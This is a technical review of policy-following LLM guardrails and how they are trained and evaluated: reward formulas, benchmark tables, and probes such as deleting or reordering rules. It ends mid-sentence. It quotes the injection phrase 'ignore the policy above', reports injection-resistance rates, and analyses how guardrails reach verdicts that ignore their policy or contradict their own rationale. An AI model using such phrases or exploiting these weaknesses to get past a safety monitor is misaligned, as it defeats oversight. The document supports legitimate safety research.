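*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a guardrail by reinforcement learning. The guardrail is given 18 risk categories in its prompt and must write out its reasoning before it answers "safe" or "unsafe". During training, the model attempts an answer, a program scores the attempt on its format and verdict, and high-scoring attempts become more likely. A developer can later replace the 18 categories with others. But the list never changes during training, so a model can learn to give the right verdict without using the list.

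*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) varies the list of categories that the guardrail sees in training. The training data come from six existing datasets with a total of 19 taxonomies and 167 policies, including the human-resources rules of 11 technology companies and rules for education. Each prompt contains an instruction, a list of categories, the message to check and the required output format. The list includes only some of the taxonomy's categories, always with the correct one among them, and sometimes an extra category called "others". The guardrail must write a rationale, then give a verdict and name the violated category. Since category names and definitions differ between taxonomies, it can hardly name the right category without consulting the list.

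Training begins with a cold start, a short round of imitation that teaches the output format. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 80 correctly labeled examples from each taxonomy and had it explain the labels policy by policy. They discarded outputs with the wrong format or labels and trained the guardrail to imitate the remaining 1,383.

The main stage uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model's way of choosing outputs, not a safety policy.) The guardrail answers the same prompt five times, and a program scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A cap limits the change in each update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.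 An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO saves computing power by using the group's average instead.

The score in GSPR is

R = format × (a₁ × verdict + a₂ × category), with a₁ = 0.55 and a₂ = 0.45.

The verdict and category each score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The format scores 1 if the output follows the required layout, stays in one language and doesn't repeat itself. It scores 0.5 if the whole output is at least two and a half times as long as the reasoning, and 0 if the output breaks the layout.

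One of the examples from Li and colleagues concerns a user who wants to make a timid dog aggressive. The assistant recommends a training method that involves "triggering and conditioning aggressive behaviors". The correct labels are "unsafe" and "animal abuse". Suppose the guardrail's five attempts are these (the attempts are invented):

| Attempt | Format | Verdict | Category | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
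| Unsafe, animal abuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Unsafe, violence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Unsafe, animal abuse, plus a long postscript | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safe, animal abuse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Safe, not applicable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The average score is 0.50. Training strongly reinforces the first attempt, discourages the last one equally, and has little effect on the other three. If all five attempts had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example.

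The fourth attempt contradicts itself, since a safe answer can't be animal abuse, but it still gets 0.45 because the formula scores the two labels separately. The formula also doesn't score the quality of the rationale, so an attempt with the right labels and a careless rationale gets 1.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar taxonomies

Li and colleagues trained two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested each on four datasets with taxonomies from the training data and four with new ones. They also trained Zheng and colleagues' method on the same data, keeping its fixed list of policies. The figures are average accuracies in percent, with the verdict first and the category second:

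| Guardrail | Familiar taxonomies | New taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| **Built on Qwen2.5-7B** | | |
| No guardrail training | 78.3 / 42.0 | 86.9 / 54.5 |
| RSafe | 84.2 / 30.2 | 91.6 / 25.2 |
| GSPR's prompt, RSafe's score | 85.5 / 67.3 | 92.8 / 74.1 |
| GSPR | 85.7 / 78.3 | 92.8 / 79.7 |
| **Built on Qwen3-8B** | | |
| No guardrail training | 83.9 / 72.1 | 92.7 / 76.5 |
| RSafe | 84.0 / 21.7 | 91.8 / 18.5 |
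| GSPR's prompt, RSafe's score | 84.4 / 66.0 | 93.0 / 72.2 |
| GSPR | 86.4 / 77.9 | 93.1 / 79.9 |

The large differences are all in the category column. RSafe's training made both models worse at naming categories than before. Switching to GSPR's prompt recovers most of the loss, even without a reward for the category. This may be because the list varies or because the prompt asks for a category; the experiment doesn't separate the two. The category reward and the cold start together account for most of the remaining gain.

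The verdicts improve much less. With new taxonomies, GSPR beats RSafe by just over one percentage point. With Qwen3-8B as the base, it beats the untrained model by only 0.4 points.

I think the way Li and colleagues sample categories explains much of this. They always include the correct category in the list, so a harmful message remains "unsafe" whichever other categories the program draws. The guardrail can learn that verdict without using the list, which it needs only to choose the category. The Llama Guard team avoided this by sometimes deleting the violated category, which made the verdict depend on the list too. GSPR's results are therefore decent evidence that a guardrail can learn to choose the right category from an unfamiliar list, but weak evidence that the list controls what the guardrail blocks.

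The new taxonomies largely overlap with the training data, which covers hate, violence, self-harm and other subjects under different names and groupings. One of the four test sets contains only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flags everything would score 100% on it. In another, Do-Not-Answer, 854 of 939 responses are safe. A guardrail that always answered "safe" would be right 90.9% of the time there, compared with 91.3% for GSPR on Qwen2.5. GSPR's F1 there is 38.8, below RSafe's 47.4.

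The cold start matters more for the older model. Without it, category accuracy with familiar taxonomies falls from 78.3% to 54.1% on Qwen2.5, but only from 77.9% to 74.0% on Qwen3. The case for GRPO over PPO is less convincing because, by Li and colleagues' description, the GRPO model in the comparison had a cold start and the PPO model did not. They report that with new taxonomies GRPO reaches 92.8% on verdicts and 79.7% on categories, against 93.5% and 76.4% for PPO, and conclude that GRPO gives the better balance. Without a cold start, GRPO reaches only 91.0% and 56.1%, clearly worse than PPO.

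### What it takes to change a rule

Suppose the pharmacy decides to allow the worried parent's request for a list of illegal pill sellers to block. With a guardrail like GSPR, a developer adds a line to the prompt, and no other change is needed if the guardrail follows it.

With a constitutional classifier, the developer edits the constitution, generates requests from parents and from buyers who pretend to be parents, retrains the model and recalibrates its thresholds. The training takes little compute. HaloGuard's small model took 8 hours on two H100 graphics processors, and the large one took 31 hours. Generating and checking the data adds to this, but *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report how much.

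A constitution of one or two rules needs far less data, so retraining can be worthwhile. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) generated a training set from a single rule, such as a ban on disclosing individual employees' GPS coordinates, and a handful of unlabelled examples. They compared the resulting guardrails with gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that reads the rule in its prompt. On human-curated tests of four rules or tasks, a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model was as accurate on one and three or four percentage points more accurate on the others. Mazza and Levi both work for the company Plurai, and each test contains between 112 and 200 examples, so a three-point gap can come down to three or four messages. Even so, the smaller model did at least as well, and it can run cheaply on every message.

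### Habits that the training data pass on

A generator's labels are accurate only if it applies the rule correctly. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that an LLM asked for "unsafe" examples produces what it was trained to treat as unsafe, regardless of the developer's policy. For example, a generator that treats every question about opioids as risky might label a patient's question about a dose as a violation of the pharmacy's clause. Generators also tend to write harmless examples that are too easy to classify, and a guardrail trained on those may refuse too much.

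Style is another problem, because LLMs write cleaner and longer prompts than people do. HaloGuard's generated prompts ran roughly one length category longer than requested, so its developers asked for shorter prompts than they wanted. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) spreads the writing over 74 open models so that no single model's habits dominate. In *Fence* (2026), a second LLM tries to tell synthetic samples from real ones and explains how it could tell. The generator then uses the explanation to write more convincing samples.

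Requiring judges to agree on labels will also tend to remove the cases for which a rule needs clarification. Mazza and Levi have one LLM defend each proposed label before a panel of LLM judges, and the generator rewrites the example unless all the judges agree. In one of their cases, the rule concerns users who repeat the same message three times. A user asks whether adding more bets to a combined wager increases the payout, then whether it decreases the payout, then whether removing some lowers it. The judges disagree about whether these are one question or three. The generator then replaces one of the questions with an unrelated one, and the judges accept the new version. But the user no longer asks three similar questions, so the example can't teach the guardrail whether such questions count as repetition.

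Reinforcement learning on existing datasets avoids some of these problems because it needs no new messages or labels, but it trains the guardrail on other people's judgments. GSPR rewards verdicts that match the dataset's label, even when the label conflicts with the policy in the prompt. LLMs also wrote or annotated much of the data. According to Li and colleagues, 87% of the WildGuard dataset is synthetic, and the dataset that supplied the rules on human resources and education relies heavily on LLM annotation without careful checking.

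### Which guardrails explain themselves

Like the constitutional classifiers, HaloGuard produces no rationale. It outputs a category with its verdict, so a reviewer can see which policy the model associated with a message but not why. GSPR does produce a short rationale. On Qwen2.5, its outputs average 34 words, compared with 188 for RSafe.

Two students, neither of them an author, checked 80 outputs in which GSPR's labels were correct. Both accepted the rationale as valid and based on the policy in 74 cases. Li and colleagues call the students' agreement almost perfect and report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. However, their published counts give a kappa of about 0.65. In another 80 outputs, all with wrong labels, they found 20 in which the guardrail had misread the policy and 10 in which the rationale supported a different label from the one the guardrail gave.

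A reward based only on labels can miss a faulty rationale, as in the dog example, which Li and colleagues present as a success. GSPR's task was to judge the assistant's answer, and it gave the correct labels, "unsafe" and "animal abuse". But its rationale quotes only the user's wish for a more aggressive dog and doesn't mention the assistant's advice. Under the formula, that output would earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues give ConsisGuard more direct guidance by training it on rationales distilled from another model.

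## Can a guardrail follow a policy it reads only when it decides?

A runtime policy is one the developer puts in the guardrail's prompt, next to the message under review. In the notation (R, Y) = f(C, X), the developer edits the policy C and leaves the model f unchanged.

Reading the policy at decision time suits rules that nobody would train a general safety classifier to enforce. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. The usual harm taxonomies have no category for unauthorized refunds, but an airline can write a one-line rule against them.

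But a guardrail may give the right verdict without using the policy, as the training of RSafe and GSPR allowed. To test whether it uses the policy, suppose message X violates exactly one clause, c*. A guardrail that follows its policy should give these verdicts:

- f(C, X) = unsafe
- f(C without c*, X) = safe
- f(C in a different order, X) = unsafe

An ordinary benchmark score covers only the first line.

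### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of the company's open gpt-oss models. They come in two sizes, 120b and 20b, and anyone can download and modify them. The developer chooses how much the model reasons before it gives a verdict. The approach comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving a model policies and content to label, then using reinforcement learning to reward labels that matched human experts' judgments.

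OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner on its own products. At launch, the company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out messages on the topic, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. OpenAI has found that the approach works best when a harm is new or changing, when the domain is too nuanced for a small classifier, when training examples are scarce, or when speed matters less than a good explanation.

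The test results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and has to label each message under all of them. A message counts as correct only if every label matches the reference. The other two tests use public datasets. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
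|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An accuracy of 46.3% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each prompt contained. If a model gets each label right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all k labels right with probability aᵏ. The reported figure would then mean about 93% accuracy on each policy if prompts contained ten policies, or about 77% if they contained three.

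The comparison with the original gpt-oss models is easier to interpret. When the models had to apply several policies, training on policy labelling added 13.8 points for the large model and 11.5 for the small one. On the public datasets it added only 2.5 to 4.2 points, perhaps because they mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, which a general model can recognise without studying the policy closely. None of these tests changes the policy while keeping the content fixed, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the policy text. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the policies in its internal test had appeared in training.

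OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks. Mazza and Levi's small fine-tuned guardrails offer some support for this advice. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, so a reviewer may find rules in it that aren't in the policy.

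A guardrail that takes its policy from the prompt is also exposed to prompt injections, such as a message containing "ignore the policy above". OpenAI trained the models to prioritize system instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. It tested whether user messages could make the models output "access granted" against their instructions. The large model resisted 72.8% of the time and the small one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which isn't what the safeguard models are for, so it is only weak evidence about attacks on a guardrail classifying content.

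### DynaGuard and DynaBench

Hoover and colleagues tried to teach a guardrail to read rules by training it on many policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of three LLMs, and removed the ambiguous ones. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". They combined and paraphrased rules to produce 40,000 policies. LLMs then wrote conversations in which a company's chatbot followed or broke its policy.

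GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, since LLMs check a conversation more reliably against a single rule than against a long list. If the chatbot broke any rule, the whole conversation counted as a violation. The guardrail has to reach the same answer when given the full list. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

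The resulting benchmark, DynaBench, has a separate test set of 543 examples, with 13.8 rules per policy on average and as many as 91. People wrote an outline of each test conversation, and LLMs helped with the dialogue. None of the test set's rules appear in the training set. Some test policies prohibit language that counts as safe under ordinary taxonomies, while others allow content that might be flagged under one, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

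The guardrail, DynaGuard, first trained on 80,000 labelled examples, half from DynaBench and half from four existing safety datasets. A third of the training samples included a rationale before the label. Reinforcement learning on 11,000 more samples followed, using GRPO. The developer can request a rationale or an immediate verdict. In the reasoning mode, Hoover and colleagues report these F1 scores:

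| Model | Average of six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

GuardReasoner has the best average on ordinary harms but does very badly on DynaBench. The poor result is hardly surprising, because its developers never meant it to take a policy. Still, the gap shows that a good score on standard benchmarks is weak evidence that a guardrail can follow rules.

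Hoover and colleagues provide better evidence that the training data matter, because they trained Qwen3-4B with the same recipe on different datasets. The model scored 26.7 on DynaBench before this training, 33.3 after training only on the safety data, and 75.4 after training only on DynaBench's training set. The rules in the test set were new to it, so it must have learned something more general than a list of rules. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with DynaBench's style of customer-service conversation, though.

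Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard's feedback on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. DynaGuard compared Ministral-8B's answers with the instructions and explained any violation, after which Ministral got another try. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, whereas with feedback from three other guardrails it stayed at 57.3% or fell slightly. DynaGuard had never trained on these instructions, so its useful explanations probably drew on the text in the prompt. Some of the gain may come simply from second attempts, however, because a guardrail that rarely flags anything gives Ministral few chances to improve.

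### AdaGuard and the reward for naming the right rules

*AdaGuard* extends runtime policies to agents, which are LLMs that act through tools such as email and file storage. Sending the same document to the same address may be allowed in one company and forbidden in another. The guardrail receives a policy and a record of what the agent did, writes an analysis, and lists every rule the agent broke. If the agent broke none, it answers "NR".

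Its developers built a dataset called AdaptiveSafety, with 10,939 training examples, 1,000 test examples, and policies of up to 100 rules. Some variants keep the agent's record fixed and change a permission, a threshold or an exception in the policy. Others keep the policy fixed and change what the agent did, such as refusing a request instead of carrying it out. A third group reorders the rules, renames their identifiers, or adds relevant rules that the agent didn't break. The variants give the guardrail examples of both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that shouldn't.

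After supervised training on these examples, the developers used SafePO, a variant of GRPO. The guardrail answers each prompt eight times, and a program compares the predicted list of rules P with the correct list G. It first calculates how far the two lists overlap:

F_set = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (length of P + length of G)

F_seq uses the same formula but counts only the longest series of rules that appears in the same order in both lists. The reward is then:

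- 1 if the lists are identical
- 0.8 + 0.15 × F_seq if the rules are right but in the wrong order
- −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq if the rules are wrong or incomplete
- −1 if the output is malformed or names a rule that isn't in the policy

Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 5 of a policy with 20 rules (an invented case):

| Guardrail's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1.000 |
| 5, 2 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
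| 2, 7 | 0.125 |
| NR | −0.500 |
| 2, 5, 31 | −1.000 |

Reporting one of the two violations earns more than reporting none, which a plain safe-or-unsafe reward couldn't distinguish from other errors. (Long answers with wrong lists also lose up to 0.05.)

In training, SafePO also gives the verdict two thirds of the total weight and the analysis one third, regardless of their lengths. If every token counted equally, a ten-token verdict after a 190-token analysis would get only 5%. Within each part, the weights depend on a separately trained model that predicts the final reward as the output grows. SafePO gives more weight to tokens after which the prediction rises if the answer's reward is above average, and to tokens after which it falls if the reward is below average. The reward does not measure whether the analysis is true.

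The accuracy and F1 scores, in percent, are:

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 / 88.7 | 76.8 / 76.1 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3 / 88.5 | 71.8 / 71.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 / 67.0 | 80.1 / 77.3 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3 / 66.9 | 74.2 / 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 / 79.7 | 83.1 / 81.3 |

Each 8B guardrail beats the other on its own team's benchmark. AdaGuard-8B leads by 25 points of accuracy on AdaptiveSafety, but DynaGuard-8B is ahead on DynaBench, where GPT-5.2, a general model, beats both. When the models have to name all the violated rules and no others, AdaGuard-8B is right on 77.1% of AdaptiveSafety examples, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2, but on DynaBench it trails GPT-5.2 by 70.7% to 82.9%. So a good part of AdaGuard-8B's large lead on AdaptiveSafety probably comes from familiarity with that dataset's conventions.

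It's not clear that SafePO helped much either. Compared with the checkpoints saved before SafePO, the 8B model gained 1.1 points of accuracy on AdaptiveSafety and 2.0 on DynaBench, but the 4B model lost 0.6 and 0.7. All the evaluations are single runs, and the earlier checkpoints ran under slightly different evaluation code. The developers acknowledge this and claim no general benefit from SafePO. They also have no ablations that would separate the effect of the reward from that of the token weighting.

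AdaptiveSafety includes the same agent record under two different policies, so it could be used to test policy following directly. But *AdaGuard* doesn't report how often the guardrail gets both versions right. Overall accuracy can be high even if the guardrail gets only one of the two verdicts right in many pairs.

### What happens when the violated clause disappears

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, did run such a test. (Nanxi Li, the first author, is not the Li who led the work on GSPR.) They took examples that violated a policy, deleted only the violated rule or rules, and left the others in place. The correct verdict then becomes "safe". These are the shares of verdicts that correctly changed:

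| Model | Verdict changes to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The two Qwen models are general LLMs, while DynaGuard is the specialist. In the other 64% of cases, DynaGuard flagged content that no longer violated any rule in its prompt. It may have applied one of the remaining rules too broadly or reacted to how the conversation looked.

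DynaGuard seems to need some rules in the prompt before it flags a conversation. When Li and colleagues deleted the entire policy, the F1 of all three models fell below 6% because they answered "safe" to almost everything. But the specific rule that a conversation breaks matters much less than it should.

In another probe, Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules. They used 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which exactly one rule determines each label. Reordering the rules doesn't change what any of them means, so every verdict should stay the same. The results in percent were:

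| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.64 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.13 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.66 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.73 |

DynaGuard loses 7.4 points and drops from first place to second. GuardReasoner's accuracy improves, even though its verdicts are the least consistent of the four. Accuracy reflects only the net change, so verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong. The same effect hides inconsistency in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy is almost identical before and after.

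Li and colleagues also publish spreads of 31 to 47 points around the consistency rates. Any yes-or-no outcome with mean p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which for DynaGuard's 86.73% is 33.9 points, the same as the published spread. The spreads, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily, therefore add no information to the rates.

### Why accuracy can't settle the matter

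A guardrail that answers "safe" to everything would score 51% on DynaBench's test set, which has 276 compliant examples and 267 violations. Li and colleagues made a harder version of the test set by shuffling half of the rule lists and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the violations. The deletions turn about 80 violations into compliant examples, which raises the same guardrail's accuracy to about 66%.

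On that version, Qwen3-4B scores 63.1%, its thinking version 65.0%, and DynaGuard-4B 59.5%, all slightly below the guardrail that never flags anything. The guardrail that never flags anything would also be correct whenever someone deleted a violated rule, so deleting a rule is an informative test only if the verdict was "unsafe" before the deletion.

This makes the 64% for Qwen3-4B hard to interpret. Li and colleagues probably ran the deletion probe on the harder version of DynaBench rather than on GuardSet-X, because the F1 scores they give alongside the probe match those from that version. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 there imply that it caught only about a fifth of the violations, so it can't have changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" on 64% of them. The percentage may cover only the violations it had flagged, which would be about 37 examples, or it may count every "safe" answer after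 the deletion, including those where Qwen3-4B had also answered "safe" before it. The description doesn't make clear which.

DynaGuard's 36% is harder to dismiss. Even if the figure covers only the violations DynaGuard had flagged, that would still be about 100 examples, and most of the verdicts failed to change.

The cause of this failure is less certain. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded an ability that general models retain, but they compare DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B rather than Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Running the deletion probe on Qwen3-8B would show whether the ability was there before the training. They also describe DynaGuard as a non-reasoning guardrail, although it has a reasoning mode. The 82% for Qwen3-4B with thinking suggests that this mode might matter.

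They also suspect that DynaGuard overfitted to DynaBench's wording and order. It can't have memorised the test rules, because Hoover and colleagues kept those out of training. But the conversations in DynaBench's training set were written for their policies, so when a chatbot seems to misbehave, there is usually a rule against what it did. A guardrail trained on these conversations could learn to flag apparent misbehaviour without checking that the policy forbids it.

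Li and colleagues have a competing guardrail, also called LPG, which compresses most of its reasoning into a form that nobody can read. They don't report its result on the deletion probe. On the harder version of DynaBench, it scores 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scores 71.8%, a difference of two examples out of 543. During training, LPG received a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules for each example, which should help it handle reordering. But the lists for unsafe examples always included the violated rule, just as GSPR's lists always included the correct category, so LPG had no obvious way to learn what to do when that rule is missing.

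The deletion probe covers one specialised guardrail and two general-purpose variants of one model, apparently on a single dataset. It shows that a guardrail built for runtime policies can score well on benchmarks without depending on the clause it is supposed to enforce, but not how common this problem is.

### The same image under two policies

Guardrails for images provide a broader test. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts from 265 images. Each image appears with about seven or eight different sets of policies, and all but three of the images are acceptable under some sets and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy may permit an educational picture containing nudity that a strict family policy blocks.

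Song and colleagues separated what an image shows from whether it is allowed. Three vision-language models recorded attributes such as "real weapon" or "medical context", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to the attributes. The correct label for an image therefore changes only when the policy changes. People who took the test without seeing the labels answered 88% of one half correctly and 90% of the other.

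Their main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image and risk category, a program finds every pair of prompts with opposite correct labels. A pair counts only if the guardrail gets both right:

PSS = the average, over all images and categories, of (pairs with both answers right / all pairs)

Tossing a coin to block or allow each image would get both answers right a quarter of the time. Always giving the same answer would score zero. These are the averages over the two halves of the benchmark:

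| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.4 gets almost half of the pairs right and GuardReasoner-VL-3B gets about one in thirty. None of the six existing specialised guardrails that Song and colleagues tested scores above 10.5, well below chance. They mostly judge the image, and their verdicts hardly change when the policy does.

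PolicyShiftGuard does much better because its training includes the pairs. In the last stage of training, the model sees one image with a policy that blocks it (q⁺) and one that allows it (q⁻). Let s be the model's score for blocking the image. An additional term in the training loss is

L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

The loss is zero once the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the permissive one by a margin m. The model can't reduce this loss by recognising what is in the image alone, since the image is the same under both policies. Without this loss term, but with the same extra data, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

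In an earlier training stage, Song and colleagues randomised the order of the policies and their identifiers, which raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on unfamiliar policies by 9.7. Training the model to ignore a rule's position evidently doesn't, by itself, teach it where the rule's boundary lies.

Half of the benchmark uses 12 policies absent from the model's training data, which is closer to what a developer with a new rule would experience. On this half, the 7B model's F1 falls from 86.8 to 67.0, but its PSS falls only from 73.8 to 70.4. The 3B model does worse, with an F1 of 47.8 and a PSS of 50.5. Gemini, which was not trained on any of these policies, has a higher F1 than both on this half (74.2) but gets fewer pairs right than the 7B model.

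PolicyShiftGuard-7B also outscored the seven other models and guardrails that Song and colleagues ran on SafeEditBench, a benchmark that Piao and colleagues released in March 2026. The benchmark combines images with five different policies but has no score for matched pairs. PolicyShiftGuard-7B reached a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 for each class) of 61.7, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no guardrail training, and 45.6 for Piao and colleagues' own guardrail. It's encouraging that the skill carries over to another team's policies. But Song and colleagues' own policies are all short and structured, and mostly in English, so their results may not hold for a long legal document or a hastily written policy.

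### Smaller edits to a policy

Developers more often tighten a limit or split a category in two than delete a rule or replace a whole policy. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested these smaller edits on a guardrail for agents, which has two billion parameters and writes no rationale. Its policies sit in a tree with 73 end points, such as phishing or the EU's data protection law. The guardrail first chooses an end point for the action under review, then judges the action by the rules there.

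Hu and colleagues kept the guardrail's weights fixed and edited five families of rules. They prepared 30 actions whose correct label changes with the edit and 30 controls whose label stays the same. The controls matter because a guardrail might react to an edit by flagging everything nearby. Jev-Guard produces both a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate safe-or-unsafe verdict, and the two disagreed:

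| Output | Actions whose label changes | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

One edit cut the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The first output still called all six affected actions compliant. The second output correctly called them "unsafe", but it also flagged six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which both limits allow.

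After a category was split, Jev-Guard still labelled 20 of 24 actions correctly, but the four it got wrong were the only ones that needed the new, narrower categories. For example, reading a file called passwords_0.json should have moved from "credential access" to "password file access", but Jev-Guard labelled it a benign workspace action. Just reversing the order of the categories cut the number of correct answers from 23 to 18.

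Rearranging the tree could also reduce accuracy. Moving one end point up to the root changed none of 200 decisions about where to send an action, but inserting an extra level among the cybersecurity policies cut the correct decisions in that area from 40 to 22 out of 50. The other policy areas were unaffected.

As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, these are small, constructed samples from one version of one guardrail. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning might handle the edits better. The results still show why a developer should test an edit on the messages it is meant to affect as well as on ordinary traffic. In the category split, overall accuracy was 83% even though the edit failed completely.

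Even when the guardrail applies an edited rule correctly, the edit may not change what the product does. When Jev-Guard runs inside an agent, a separate permission step determines whether an action goes ahead, and that step uses neither the guardrail's diagnosis nor the rules in the tree. Hu and colleagues separated the two on purpose, because an investigator may have a good reason to save a phishing email. A developer who adds a prohibition to the tree therefore changes only the diagnosis, and has to change the permissions as well to stop the action.

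## Does the verdict follow from the written reasoning?

A guardrail can apply the right clause in its rationale and still give the wrong verdict. It might write that a request breaks the rule on illegal medicine sales, then label it "safe". A reviewer would later find a correct analysis of a request that the product had already let through. Wang and colleagues call this failure the deliberation-to-enforcement gap. In May 2026 they published ConsisGuard, a guardrail trained to avoid it. They claim that a guardrail classifies messages more accurately when its verdict follows from correct reasoning about the policy, and that training can strengthen the connection between reasoning and verdict inside the model.

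### Grounding, entailment and their average

Wang and colleagues score two steps separately. Policy grounding, S_pg, measures whether the rationale applies the constitution correctly to the message. A well-grounded rationale identifies the risk, cites or paraphrases the relevant rule, and connects that rule to the message. Decision entailment, S_de, measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. An LLM acts as the judge for both scores, and their weighted average is the policy execution consistency:

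S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

A verdict can depart from its rationale in two directions. Under-enforcement means that the guardrail recognises a harm but answers "safe". With the pharmacy's constitution, it might look like this (all the rationales here are invented):

> The user wants websites that sell sleeping pills without a prescription. Violation (a) covers this. Verdict: safe.

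Over-enforcement means that the guardrail judges the content acceptable but answers "unsafe":

> The user forgot a blood pressure tablet and asks about the next dose. The permitted list covers missed doses. Verdict: unsafe.

The grounding is perfect in both cases, and only the last step fails. The opposite can happen too:

> The user wants to take two tablets at once, which is getting high under violation (b). Verdict: unsafe.

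This verdict follows from the rationale, so its entailment is perfect. But the rationale misreads the clause, and the patient still gets no answer.

An average can't tell these failures apart. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the judge scores each step from 1 to 10:

| Guardrail's output | S_pg | S_de | S_pec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reasoning, loosely connected verdict | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct reasoning, opposite verdict | 10 | 2 | 6 |
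| Misread clause, matching verdict | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Averaging over many messages hides even more. If a guardrail scores 10 on both steps for 95 messages, and 10 and 1 for the other five, its average consistency is 9.78 even though it contradicted itself on one message in 20.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem when they count gaps, because they compare S_de alone with a threshold. But they select training data using the combined score and report it in their main tables, and they don't publish the value of λ.

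### How the guardrail learns to reason from a policy

Training starts with messages and labels from GuardReasoner's training data. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, acts as the teacher. It receives the constitution, a message and the correct label, and writes a rationale that justifies the label. The judge scores each rationale, and Wang and colleagues discard those whose S_pec falls below a threshold. The guardrail, called the student, learns to imitate the rest. Its loss is

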